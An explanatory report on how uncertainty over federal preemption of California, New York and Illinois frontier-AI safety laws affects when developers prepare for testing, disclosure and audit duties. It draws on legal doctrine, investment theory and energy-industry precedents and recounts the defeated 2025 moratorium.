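# Federal preemption uncertainty and frontier labs' preparation for state AI testing mandates

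## What federal preemption is and what state AI laws ask developers to do

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress and the state legislatures often regulate the same companies, and under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for the companies that train the most capable AI models, while the White House and some members of Congress have sought to remove such laws. These companies therefore have to decide whether to hire staff, write procedures and engage outside checkers to meet requirements that might not last.

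### How federal law displaces state law

Federal preemption comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sorts the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption and two kinds of implied preemption, field and conflict.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids any state law that relates to an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court later relied on it to stop a state effort to police airline fare advertising. In field preemption, courts infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate a subject, which they can do when federal rules are thorough enough or the federal interest is dominant enough. Even a state law that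 agrees with federal law is invalid in a preempted field. For example, states may not set their own radiation safety rules for nuclear reactors, although California could block new reactors on economic grounds.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state rules, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out state-law claims over car safety because they conflicted with a federal safety scheme, even though the statute's preemption clause did not cover the claims.

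Field and conflict preemption have had little basis in frontier AI because Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models that a state law could conflict with. For this reason, Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, doubted that existing federal regulations would preempt many state AI laws. Courts also sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers, which include public safety. They apply this presumption unevenly, so a developer could not rely on it.

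If Congress legislates, the statute's wording will determine how much state law survives. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling bars them from requiring more. The federal meat inspection statute sets a ceiling by banning state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that this ban displaced California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules. Under two other statutes with similar wording, the Court let state duties stand where they matched federal duties. An AI statute drafted this way might therefore preserve a state reporting duty that matched a federal one and displace one with no federal equivalent.

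### Agencies, executive orders and the other federal levers

A federal agency can also preempt state law, since a valid federal regulation is federal law. But an agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, so a rule on a subject over which Congress has given it no authority is invalid and preempts nothing. Nearly two dozen state attorneys general made this argument to the Federal Communications Commission in December 2025, writing that a ruling purporting to override state AI laws would be "struck down as invalid" (quoted in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, 2025). Attorneys general have a professional interest in defending state laws, but Gibson Dunn, a law firm with business clients, also thought agencies were unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption (*President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, 2025).

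An executive order has even less force. It is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and Congress does not vote on it. The president can use one to send the Justice Department to court or to start an agency proceeding, but the state law stays in force until something with the legal authority to remove it does so. The order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025 "does not itself preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law", according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

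A moratorium is a federal ban, for a set number of years, on making or enforcing certain state laws. It amounts to express preemption with an end date, so it takes an act of Congress. It need not replace the state laws with federal rules, and state duties may return when it expires, so developers have to plan for it differently than for outright repeal. Under the Constitution, Congress may regulate private parties but may not give orders to states, so a preemption clause has to give private parties a right or place a restriction on them. Adkins and colleagues explain that the airline clause is worded like an order to states but is constitutional because it gives airlines a right to operate free of state rules on fares.

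The federal government can also attach conditions to grants and withhold money from states whose AI laws it dislikes. Those laws remain valid, but states can lose funding for keeping them. Bullock thought the grant conditions were the part of the December 2025 order with the most potential to affect state legislation, though rich states such as California and New York could afford to go without the money.

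Finally, the federal government or a company can sue by arguing that a state law violates the Constitution itself. The usual theory is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts derive from Congress's power over interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court indicated that state laws generally survive this challenge unless they purposely favor in-state business. Challengers prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that proposals such as New York's fail that test because they are unlikely to make residents much safer. Bullock replies that weighing those benefits is a legislature's job, and that *Pike* concerned where to pack cantaloupes and expressly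 distinguished safety laws. Bullock's argument fits the precedents better, at least for laws that treat developers alike wherever they are based.

### Four duties that all pass for "testing"

The three state laws have similar definitions and thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses how closely Illinois followed the other two. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, and has the heaviest duties. The laws address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,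 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Commentators often describe these laws as testing mandates. The phrase runs together four duties that call for quite different preparation.

State laws require frontier developers to follow the testing commitments they publish, but no state prescribes a particular test of a developer's own models or a passing score. California's statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities. If a company's framework promises a bioweapons evaluation before every release, the company is legally required to run it and faces a penalty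 of up to $1 million for skipping it. The law requires less testing from a company that promises less. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* work the same way.

The core requirement of all three laws is that developers publish how they test. Besides the framework, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments and their results, and it can be part of a system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a model.

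None of the three states requires external evaluation, a test of the model's capabilities or safeguards by people outside the company, but they do require disclosure about it. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and the transparency report must state the "extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A truthful "not at all" would seem to satisfy the plain wording of the reporting clause. Some outside testing does happen before release. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists agreements between the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No state law requires these agreements, so they are not evidence of compliance with one.

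Only Illinois requires annual third-party audits, starting in 2028. The statute describes an "independent audit of compliance", in which an outside auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, including whether it ran the tests it promised and published the required information. The auditor does not have to test any models, and a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

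The audit Illinois requires is closer to a compliance review than a model test, but some secondary sources mislabel it. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) files it as a "testing requirement". CSIS lists it under third-party model evaluations and calls it a hard obligation. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the audit correctly in its text, but has a headline about audits "of AI models". Readers who rely on these labels would expect developers to arrange outside model tests to comply with the Illinois law.

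| Duty of a large frontier developer | California (in force since January 1, 2026) | New York (from January 1, 2027) | Illinois (from January 1, 2027, with later dates as marked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test its own models | Only as its own framework provides | Only as its own framework provides | Only as its own framework provides, from 2028 |
| Publish how it tests | Yes | Yes | Yes: transparency reports from 2027, framework from 2028 |
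| Submit to external evaluation before release | No, but it must disclose any outside role | No, but it must disclose any outside role | No, but it must disclose any outside role |
| Submit to a third-party audit | No | No | Yes, annually from 2028 |

As of early December 2026, only California's requirements are binding, and no developer yet has to undergo an audit in any of these states. In late July, DLA Piper knew of no other U.S. AI law that required third-party audits. Virginia had ordered a study of independent verification, and a Michigan bill that would require an outside check was not close to passing, according to CSIS.

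### What a developer has to build

Compliance capacity is the staff, records, procedures, contracts and access arrangements that a developer needs to meet these duties. These parts differ in reuse value, which here means how much they would still be worth to the company if the state duty behind them disappeared.

To comply with almost any law on frontier models, a developer would need staff to run and interpret tests, written rules on who decides what when a model crosses a threshold, and records of what it did. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the European Union's code of practice and a set of voluntary commitments from 2024, and found the same four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Much of this capacity also predates the state laws. The California legislature found that the major developers had "already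 voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry practice. An evaluation team alone is therefore weak evidence that a state law caused a developer to prepare.

Incident reporting procedures carry over between states nearly as well, though the deadlines differ. California allows 15 days after a critical safety incident is discovered. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the company has reason to believe one has occurred, and all three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A team that can meet the 72-hour limit can also meet California's 15-day limit. All three laws let state officials designate an equivalent federal reporting rule, which a developer may then follow instead. In Illinois, the federal rule must also come with equivalent third-party audits. A federal rule could therefore replace a state reporting duty without preempting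 it, and the reporting team's work would change little.

Some of the paperwork is useful in only one or two states. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Only Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. These tasks probably cost little compared with an evaluation team, so a company loses little by preparing for them if the law is later preempted.

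The same vetting, confidentiality terms and secure rooms can serve both outside evaluators and auditors, but the two need different access. An evaluator needs to work with the model, sometimes before release, without being able to leak it. An auditor mainly needs documents, including the unredacted versions of what the company published. The Illinois General Assembly lets a developer require that the review take place on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Model access for evaluators has uses that do not depend on any state's law, while a document room for auditors has fewer such uses.

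The auditor contract is the part most exposed to preemption, and for now only Illinois requires one. The statute bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, bars fees that depend on the findings, and requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. If Congress or a court removed the Illinois duty and no federal audit rule replaced it, a company would no longer legally need the contract, though the records it had assembled for the auditor would still be useful.

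## How doubt about a law's survival changes the case for preparing early

A company that prepares early wastes money if the law later disappears, but one that waits has to prepare in a hurry if the law survives, and may miss the deadline. Which risk is greater depends on how likely the law is to survive, how useful the preparation would be without it, and when the company will find out. Economists have studied this choice mostly in the energy industry, where the sums are larger than in AI compliance and the data are much better.

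### A rule for building early

Let q be the chance that a state duty survives, C the cost of building the capacity to comply with it, and B the reuse value of that capacity. Let R be the extra cost of building in a hurry, and F the expected cost of being unready when the duty begins. F includes fines, but California's $1 million maximum is small for a large frontier developer, so most of F probably comes from damage to the company's standing with customers, investors and officials.

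A developer that builds early bears a net cost of C − B whatever happens to the law. A developer that waits pays nothing if the duty disappears and C − B + R + F if it survives. Building early is therefore cheaper on average when

q > (C − B) / (C − B + R + F).

If B exceeds C, the capacity pays for itself, so the developer builds it anyway. The figures in this table are invented and could stand for millions of dollars.

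| Case | C | B | R | F | Build early if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is reusable | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Most of it is reusable | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Nothing is reusable, but being unready is very costly | 20 | 0 | 5 | 35 | 0.33 |
| Waiting costs nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 (never) |

A developer that thinks a law has a 50% chance of surviving would prepare early in the second and third cases and wait in the first. It might therefore hire an evaluation team, which would be useful even if the law didn't survive, but delay hiring an auditor that only one state requires.

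The formula is a simple case of the theory of irreversible investment, which covers spending that a firm cannot recover. Bernanke (1980) set out the theory in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983. In each period, an investor either commits to a project or waits. Waiting makes the project more expensive but may reveal that it is a bad idea. Bernanke's rule is to invest only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability of a mistake multiplied by its size. For an AI developer, the mistake is building for a duty that disappears, which happens with probability 1 − q and loses C − B. Delay costs R + F, but only if the duty survives, which has probability q. The rule becomes q(R + F) > (1 − q)(C − B), which is the formula above rearranged.

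Bernanke compares the right to invest later to a financial option, whose value the investor gives up by committing. A project can therefore be worth doing and still be worth postponing. Suppose that q is 0.6 in the first case in the table, and that ignoring a surviving duty altogether would cost the developer 50. Ignoring the duty then costs 30 on average and building early costs 20, so a developer choosing today between only those two would build. But waiting for news costs only 18 on average (0.6 times 30). Bernanke also shows that a greater risk of bad news strengthens the case for waiting, even for investors who like risk.

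*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) is a book-length treatment of the approach that covers hiring as well as equipment. Much of a developer's compliance capacity consists of people, whom it can move to other work. But it cannot recover the cost of recruiting and training them, or the time its senior staff spent on procedures that turn out to be unnecessary.

### Waiting for the doubt to clear

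The formula includes losses from waiting, but sometimes there are none. A developer's latest start date is the date a duty begins minus the time needed to prepare for it. If a hypothetical duty begins on January 1, 2028 and requires nine months of preparation, the latest start date is April 1, 2027. If a court will decide whether the law survives in February 2027, the developer can wait for the ruling and still finish on time. R and F are then zero, as in the last row of the table, and building early is never worthwhile. If the court will rule in September 2027, the developer has to choose in April without the ruling, and the full formula applies.

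The case for waiting is weaker if the ruling is years away. The duty would take effect during the litigation, and a developer that waited for the ruling would be in violation until it came. F would therefore grow, so the developer should build at a lower q. Bernanke similarly argues that uncertainty does not affect an investment decision if it will not shrink soon, because the investor would learn nothing by waiting.

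A developer can also put off some parts of the capacity longer than others. It has to start keeping records early, because an auditor cannot examine records that nobody kept. Records also cost fairly little, so the developer loses little by starting them while the law's survival is in doubt. It can sign the auditor's contract later, provided enough qualified auditors are available.

Coal power plants provide the closest test of how firms behave while a court decides whether a rule will apply to them. In 2005, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would require coal plants in the eastern United States, starting in 2010, to surrender two permits instead of one for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that they should not be included. Until the court's final ruling in December 2008, plants in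 those states had more reason than other covered plants to doubt they would have to comply.

*Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) compared the two groups. The main investment at stake was the scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas and takes 12 to 24 months to install. Among coal units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three challenging states were 12 percentage points less likely than other covered units to have one by 2009. Only 54 of the units were in those states, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 23 points. In the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), plants facing more doubt cut their pollution by 13% less on average. The 2017 working paper found little evidence that they cut it more than plants in states the rule never covered.

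The court kept Florida and Texas in the program and let Minnesota out. In 2010, units in Florida and Texas were more likely than other covered units to add a scrubber, which is consistent with their owners ordering soon after the ruling, given how long installation takes. None of the nine Minnesota units that still lacked a scrubber added one in 2010 or 2011, and their owners saved money by waiting. While they waited, owners in Florida and Texas bought permits that they would not have needed if they had installed scrubbers earlier. The uncertainty added an estimated $124 million to compliance costs, according to the published article.

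Doubt about the rule is a more convincing explanation for the difference in emissions than a dislike of pollution controls among power companies in the three states that sued. Dorsey found that the difference persisted among companies that ran plants both inside and outside those states. Plants in the three states had also responded much like the others to an earlier sulfur program that their states had not challenged in this way. Doubt had a weaker effect on plants whose regulators set their prices to cover their investments than on plants that sold power on the open market. AI developers resemble the second group in that they pay for their own compliance.

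Beliefs about a rule's survival can also change quickly. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, studied a federal rule on mercury and other toxic emissions that the EPA finalized in 2012 and planned to enforce by 2016. They inferred generator owners' beliefs by comparing closures under this rule with closures under similar but more secure state rules. They estimate that owners put the chance of enforcement at 100% in 2012, 43% in 2014 and nearly 100% in 2015. With the invented threshold of 0.67, an owner would have built in 2012, held off in 2014 and built in 2015. The estimates come from a model of owners' behavior rather than a survey, but a swing that large would matter under most plausible thresholds.

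A court ruling against a rule does not always settle whether the rule will survive or end the duty to comply with it. The court that heard the sulfur case halted the whole program in July 2008, then reversed itself in December and left the program in place while the EPA repaired it. In 2015, the Supreme Court sent the toxics rule back to the EPA for more justification but left it in force, so generators still had to comply. Gowrisankaran and colleagues note that some owners had made the mistake of installing controls for an earlier mercury rule before the courts struck it down in 2008.

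### Doubt about which duty will apply

When a state law might be preempted, a developer can be unsure whether it will face any duty, or fairly sure that it will face one but unsure which. Suppose, for illustration, that a state audit duty has a 50% chance of surviving and that, if Congress displaces it, there is a 60% chance that a federal audit duty replaces it. The developer then has an 80% chance of facing an audit duty (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), even though the state duty has only a 50% chance of surviving.

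The developer should apply the formula separately to each part of its capacity. Test records and evaluation staff would be useful for a state or a federal audit, while one state's filings and auditor contract might be useful only in that state. If both parts had a threshold of 0.67, the shared part would meet it at 0.8 and the state-specific part would not at 0.5, so the developer would build the shared capacity first and wait on the rest.

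The result is sensitive to the chance of a federal replacement. If that chance were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the chance of some audit would be 0.6, and even the shared capacity would fall below the threshold. Timing also matters, because a federal duty that began two years after the state one would give labs little reason to build in time for the state's deadline.

Renewable energy investors seem to have made a similar distinction. Many states have renewable portfolio standards, which require a certain share of electricity to come from renewable sources. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, asked whether these standards drew less investment in states with a record of reversing themselves, meaning those that had passed and then repealed a law restructuring their electricity industry. An earlier presentation, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio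 2011), counted 24 states that had passed such laws, eight of which later repealed them. After a renewable standard took effect, annual investment in new capacity rose by about 176 megawatts in states without a repeal and by 63 megawatts in states with one.

The presentation also separated demand created by a state's own standard from demand in the surrounding region. A past repeal weakened investors' response to the state's own demand but had no clear effect on their response to regional demand. A wind farm that can sell to several states is less exposed to a policy change in any one of them, much as test records are less exposed than an Illinois filing. The evidence covers fewer than 50 states and is indirect, because the repeals concerned a different policy and investors may not have read them as a warning about renewables. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if investors distinguished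 doubt about one state from doubt about the whole market.

### Being ready in order to shape the rule

Companies influence laws as well as react to them, so some might prepare earlier because a rule is in doubt. A company with a working audit process can show legislators what is practical and press for a rule that resembles its own system. It can also argue that no rule is needed because the industry already conducts audits. Both arguments are most useful while the law's future is undecided.

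The formula can include the political return on being early as one more term, S. Building early is then worthwhile when q exceeds (C − B − S) / (C − B + R + F). In the first case in the table, an S of 10 would lower the threshold from 0.67 to 0.33. S can also be negative, because a company that tells Congress a state duty is unworkable weakens its own case by meeting that duty early, and siding with a state can anger federal officials. An S of −5 would raise the threshold to 0.83.

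S has been both positive and negative for carmakers. The Clean Air Act preempts state emissions standards for vehicles but lets California set its own if the EPA grants a waiver, and other states may copy California's rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) counts 17 states, plus the District of Columbia, that have adopted at least some of them. In July 2019, as the Trump administration prepared to roll back federal standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed to voluntary emissions terms with California. In *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*, the California Air Resources Board presented the deal as a possible model for national standards.

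In September 2019, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of the four companies, and the EPA revoked California's waiver. In October, 15 other carmakers facing the same legal doubt joined the federal side in court, according to the *CARB Waiver Timeline*, a chronology by the California Air Resources Board, which was a party to the dispute. Fortune (2019) named General Motors (GM), Toyota and Fiat Chrysler among the companies planning to join.

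The four companies, now joined by Volvo, signed individual agreements with California in August 2020, while the waiver was still revoked. The agreements ran through model year 2026. Daily Maverick (2020) reported that Ford and BMW both cited "regulatory certainty". Contracting directly with the state made much of the doubt about the waiver irrelevant to the companies' own planning. Shepardson (2020) reported in *GM hits reverse on Trump effort to bar California emissions rules* that GM changed sides three months later, leaving the litigation shortly after Joe Biden won the presidential election. The Biden administration later restored the waiver.

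California's clean-car agreements with carmakers are weaker evidence of early preparation than they seem. In *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars*, the California Air Resources Board described the terms as consistent with the companies' own production plans. If so, the companies were promising to do roughly what they already intended. The deal gave them predictability and perhaps some influence over a rule that might not survive, but it does not show that doubt about the rule made them build anything sooner.

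The truck industry made a similar deal with a worse outcome. In 2023, the largest truck makers joined the Clean Truck Partnership and promised to meet California's standards even if someone challenged the state's authority to set them. The federal government revoked its permission for those standards in June 2025. Two months later, four of the companies sued to escape the agreement, according to FleetOwner's *Truck OEMs want to leave CARB's Clean Truck Partnership*. They said in their complaint that they were "caught in the crossfire", Stempel reported for Reuters. The Federal Trade Commission closed its antitrust investigation of the partnership after the four promised to abandon it and avoid similar deals with states, Asianet Newsable reported. The engine maker Cummins, which did not sue, delayed a new diesel engine and cited regulatory uncertainty, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

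In both industries, federal investigators targeted agreements with a state. A developer can keep better test records without announcing anything, so quiet preparation probably carries little risk of a federal investigation, while a public agreement with California or Illinois would carry more. A developer that prepares so it can argue against a new rule has good reason to build what suits it, such as a framework it wrote itself, but little reason to hire an auditor on a state's terms. Doubt about a law's survival could therefore lead developers to build the reusable parts of their compliance capacity sooner but hire an auditor later.

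### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

The biggest difference is cost. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that installing controls to comply with the toxics rule cost a generator $883 million. Preparing for a yearly compliance audit almost certainly costs a frontier developer far less, and much of the work is reusable. Both make C − B small, which lowers the threshold for preparing early, so legal doubt should delay AI compliance less than it delayed scrubbers.

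Preparation time may have the opposite effect. Writing procedures and organizing documents should take less time than the 12 to 24 months a scrubber needs, so a developer can start closer to the deadline. One that has done nothing a year before a duty begins may have no reason to start yet, even if it fully expects the law to survive. However, if qualified auditors were in short supply and latecomers could not find one, R and F could both be large.

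Another difference is that a power plant without a scrubber could buy permits, whereas a developer cannot pay to avoid an audit. A developer can still limit its exposure by promising less in its framework, and an outsider counting audit contracts and new hires would not notice the change.

In the toxics case, the federal rule was in doubt and the state rules were fairly secure, the reverse of the situation in AI. Settling the federal rule's fate early would have raised generators' profits by an estimated $1.39 billion, but it would also have added $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion in pollution costs, partly because fewer old plants would have closed. Doubt about AI laws probably has no comparable benefit, because a frontier developer is very unlikely to leave the business over an audit.

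Most power plant owners could also treat q as fixed, because no single plant had much effect on the outcome in court. The largest AI developers can lobby Congress and the state legislatures, so q depends partly on what they do. A developer that campaigns for preemption may delay preparing because it expects the campaign to succeed or because being visibly ready to comply would weaken the campaign, and outsiders can't tell from the delay which reason applies.

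Dorsey could compare plants facing more doubt with similar plants facing less. Frontier developers can't be compared this way because there are only a few large ones and the same state laws apply to all of them. The dates on which a developer hired staff, published procedures or signed an auditor can show whether it acted before or after a change in the legal outlook, but not when it would have acted if the law had been secure.

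## May to July 2025: the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and its defeat

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. At the time, state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models existed only as bills, so developers had to guess both whether a state would enact one and whether Congress would let the state enforce it.

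### The state bills on testing and audits

The best-known bill, California's SB 1047, had already failed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or similar harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

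From January 1, 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have read unredacted documents, assessed the company's internal controls and signed a report, which the company would have had to publish with limited redactions. Earlier amendments, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, would have started the audits in 2028.

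This was a compliance audit, like the one Illinois later enacted, but broader. The auditor would have had to judge whether the developer took "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, as well as whether it kept its own promises. Judging reasonable care would have been hard without forming a view of how dangerous the model was, although the bill did not require auditors to test models themselves.

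Startups, large technology companies and several Democratic members of Congress opposed SB 1047, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention the bill's audits. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The veto was therefore weak evidence about how California would treat a narrower bill that included an audit.

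In February 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a bill, took up the audit idea. It would have applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model. Each year, an outside auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. The developer would have had 90 days to publish the auditor's report and would have faced a penalty of up to $1 million for violations.

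An Illinois House committee approved the bill 7 to 4 in March, but it went back to the Rules Committee on April 11, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025). The moratorium did not appear until May, so it can't explain why the bill stalled.

New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature on June 12. Its amended text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), does not require annual third-party audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) grouped it with the Illinois bill as a proposal for such audits, and the summary in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* (2025) also mentions them, but both probably describe an earlier version.

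Even as amended, the New York bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Like SB 1047, it required test records that a third party could use to repeat the tests. It did not require an audit, and in June 2025 it needed only the governor's signature. The Illinois bill, which included an audit requirement, had stalled by then.

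### What the House version would have done

The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by a vote of 215 to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, includes its text in *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The moratorium would have barred state and local governments, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

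The ban would have blocked only enforcement. States could have kept their AI laws and passed new ones, and those laws would have become enforceable when the ban expired in mid-2035.

The moratorium had two exceptions. The first covered laws whose main purpose and effect was to help AI spread, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. Such a law also could not impose design, performance, documentation, liability or similar requirements on AI, unless federal law imposed the same requirement or a general law applied it equally to comparable technology. Because the text joined these conditions with "and", a general law that treated AI like comparable technology would not, read literally, have qualified unless it also aimed to help AI spread. The second exception covered any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

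The House version would almost certainly have blocked state testing mandates for frontier developers. The New York and Illinois bills regulated AI models, were not meant to speed up adoption and relied on civil penalties. A state might have argued that a duty to publish test results regulates the company, not the model. That argument would have been hard to sustain given the words "otherwise regulating" and the inclusion of "documentation" among the requirements that disqualified a law from the first exception. A state could have tried to use the second exception by adding criminal penalties to its testing duties, though this would have made the bills harder to pass.

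Opponents expected to fight the moratorium in court. The law firm DLA Piper, quoted by the Transparency Coalition, noted the argument that the moratorium violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. The moratorium was phrased as an order to states, but so is the airline clause, and developers could similarly have argued that the moratorium gave them a right to be free of state rules.

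The House bill did not replace the state testing and reporting duties with federal ones. The same section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million, but this was to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI, not for safety tests. If the House version had become law, a developer would have had no legal reason to prepare for a state audit until the early 2030s, unless Congress created a federal duty in the meantime, and almost the only reason to build audit capacity would have been that it could be reused for other purposes.

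### Why the Senate turned the ban into a funding condition

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that is not really about the budget. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. A plain ban on enforcing state laws was clearly open to such an objection.

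Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money. States would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years to remain eligible for additional funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. Senate Republicans also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" (Regulatory Oversight, *Federal Temporary Pause of State AI Laws Clears Procedural Hurdle*, 2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that the new version complied with the Byrd rule.

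The change weakened the moratorium considerably, because a state could now keep enforcing its AI laws by giving up the money. The amount at risk was disputed. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee press release from Democratic senator Maria Cantwell's office, put it at $42 billion, the size of the existing broadband program. Built In's *What Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Means for AI Regulation* (2025) said the condition applied to $500 million.

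Split evenly among the 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each and $42 billion is $840 million each, though the actual shares would have varied widely. California or New York could easily have given up $10 million to keep a frontier AI law, but giving up several hundred million dollars in rural broadband funding would have been much harder politically.

A funding condition would have freed frontier developers from state duties only if every state with such a duty accepted the money. A framework published to comply with California law is public everywhere, and a company that must hire an auditor for Illinois must do so even if New York drops its law. The Senate version could have left developers with most of the work and more uncertainty, since they would have had to predict what individual governors and legislatures would do, as well as Congress.

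### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium because she thought it would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed on a narrower version. It cut the pause to five years and exempted some kinds of state law, but kept the link to federal funds. *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), by Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the deal, lists the exempted laws as those protecting children, artists and workers, and those against identity theft.

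| Version | Length | Method | Effect on a state audit duty for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | Ten years | Direct ban on enforcement | Unenforceable in every state |
| Senate, June | Ten years | Condition on federal broadband funds | Unenforceable in states that took the funds |
| Blackburn–Cruz, late June | Five years | Condition on federal funds, with exemptions | Unenforceable in states that took the funds |

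None of the exemptions clearly covered safety duties on frontier developers. The shorter period would have helped states more than the exemptions. If the five years had started when the bill became law, the moratorium would have ended in July 2030, so it might have blocked an audit duty beginning that year for only a few months.

The exemptions did not satisfy the measure's critics. The compromise exempted state laws from the pause only if they did not place certain burdens on AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that this wording could invite extensive litigation (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). Cantwell called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies".

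Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass federal laws on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked state ones. She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium.

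The Senate adopted the amendment on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4.

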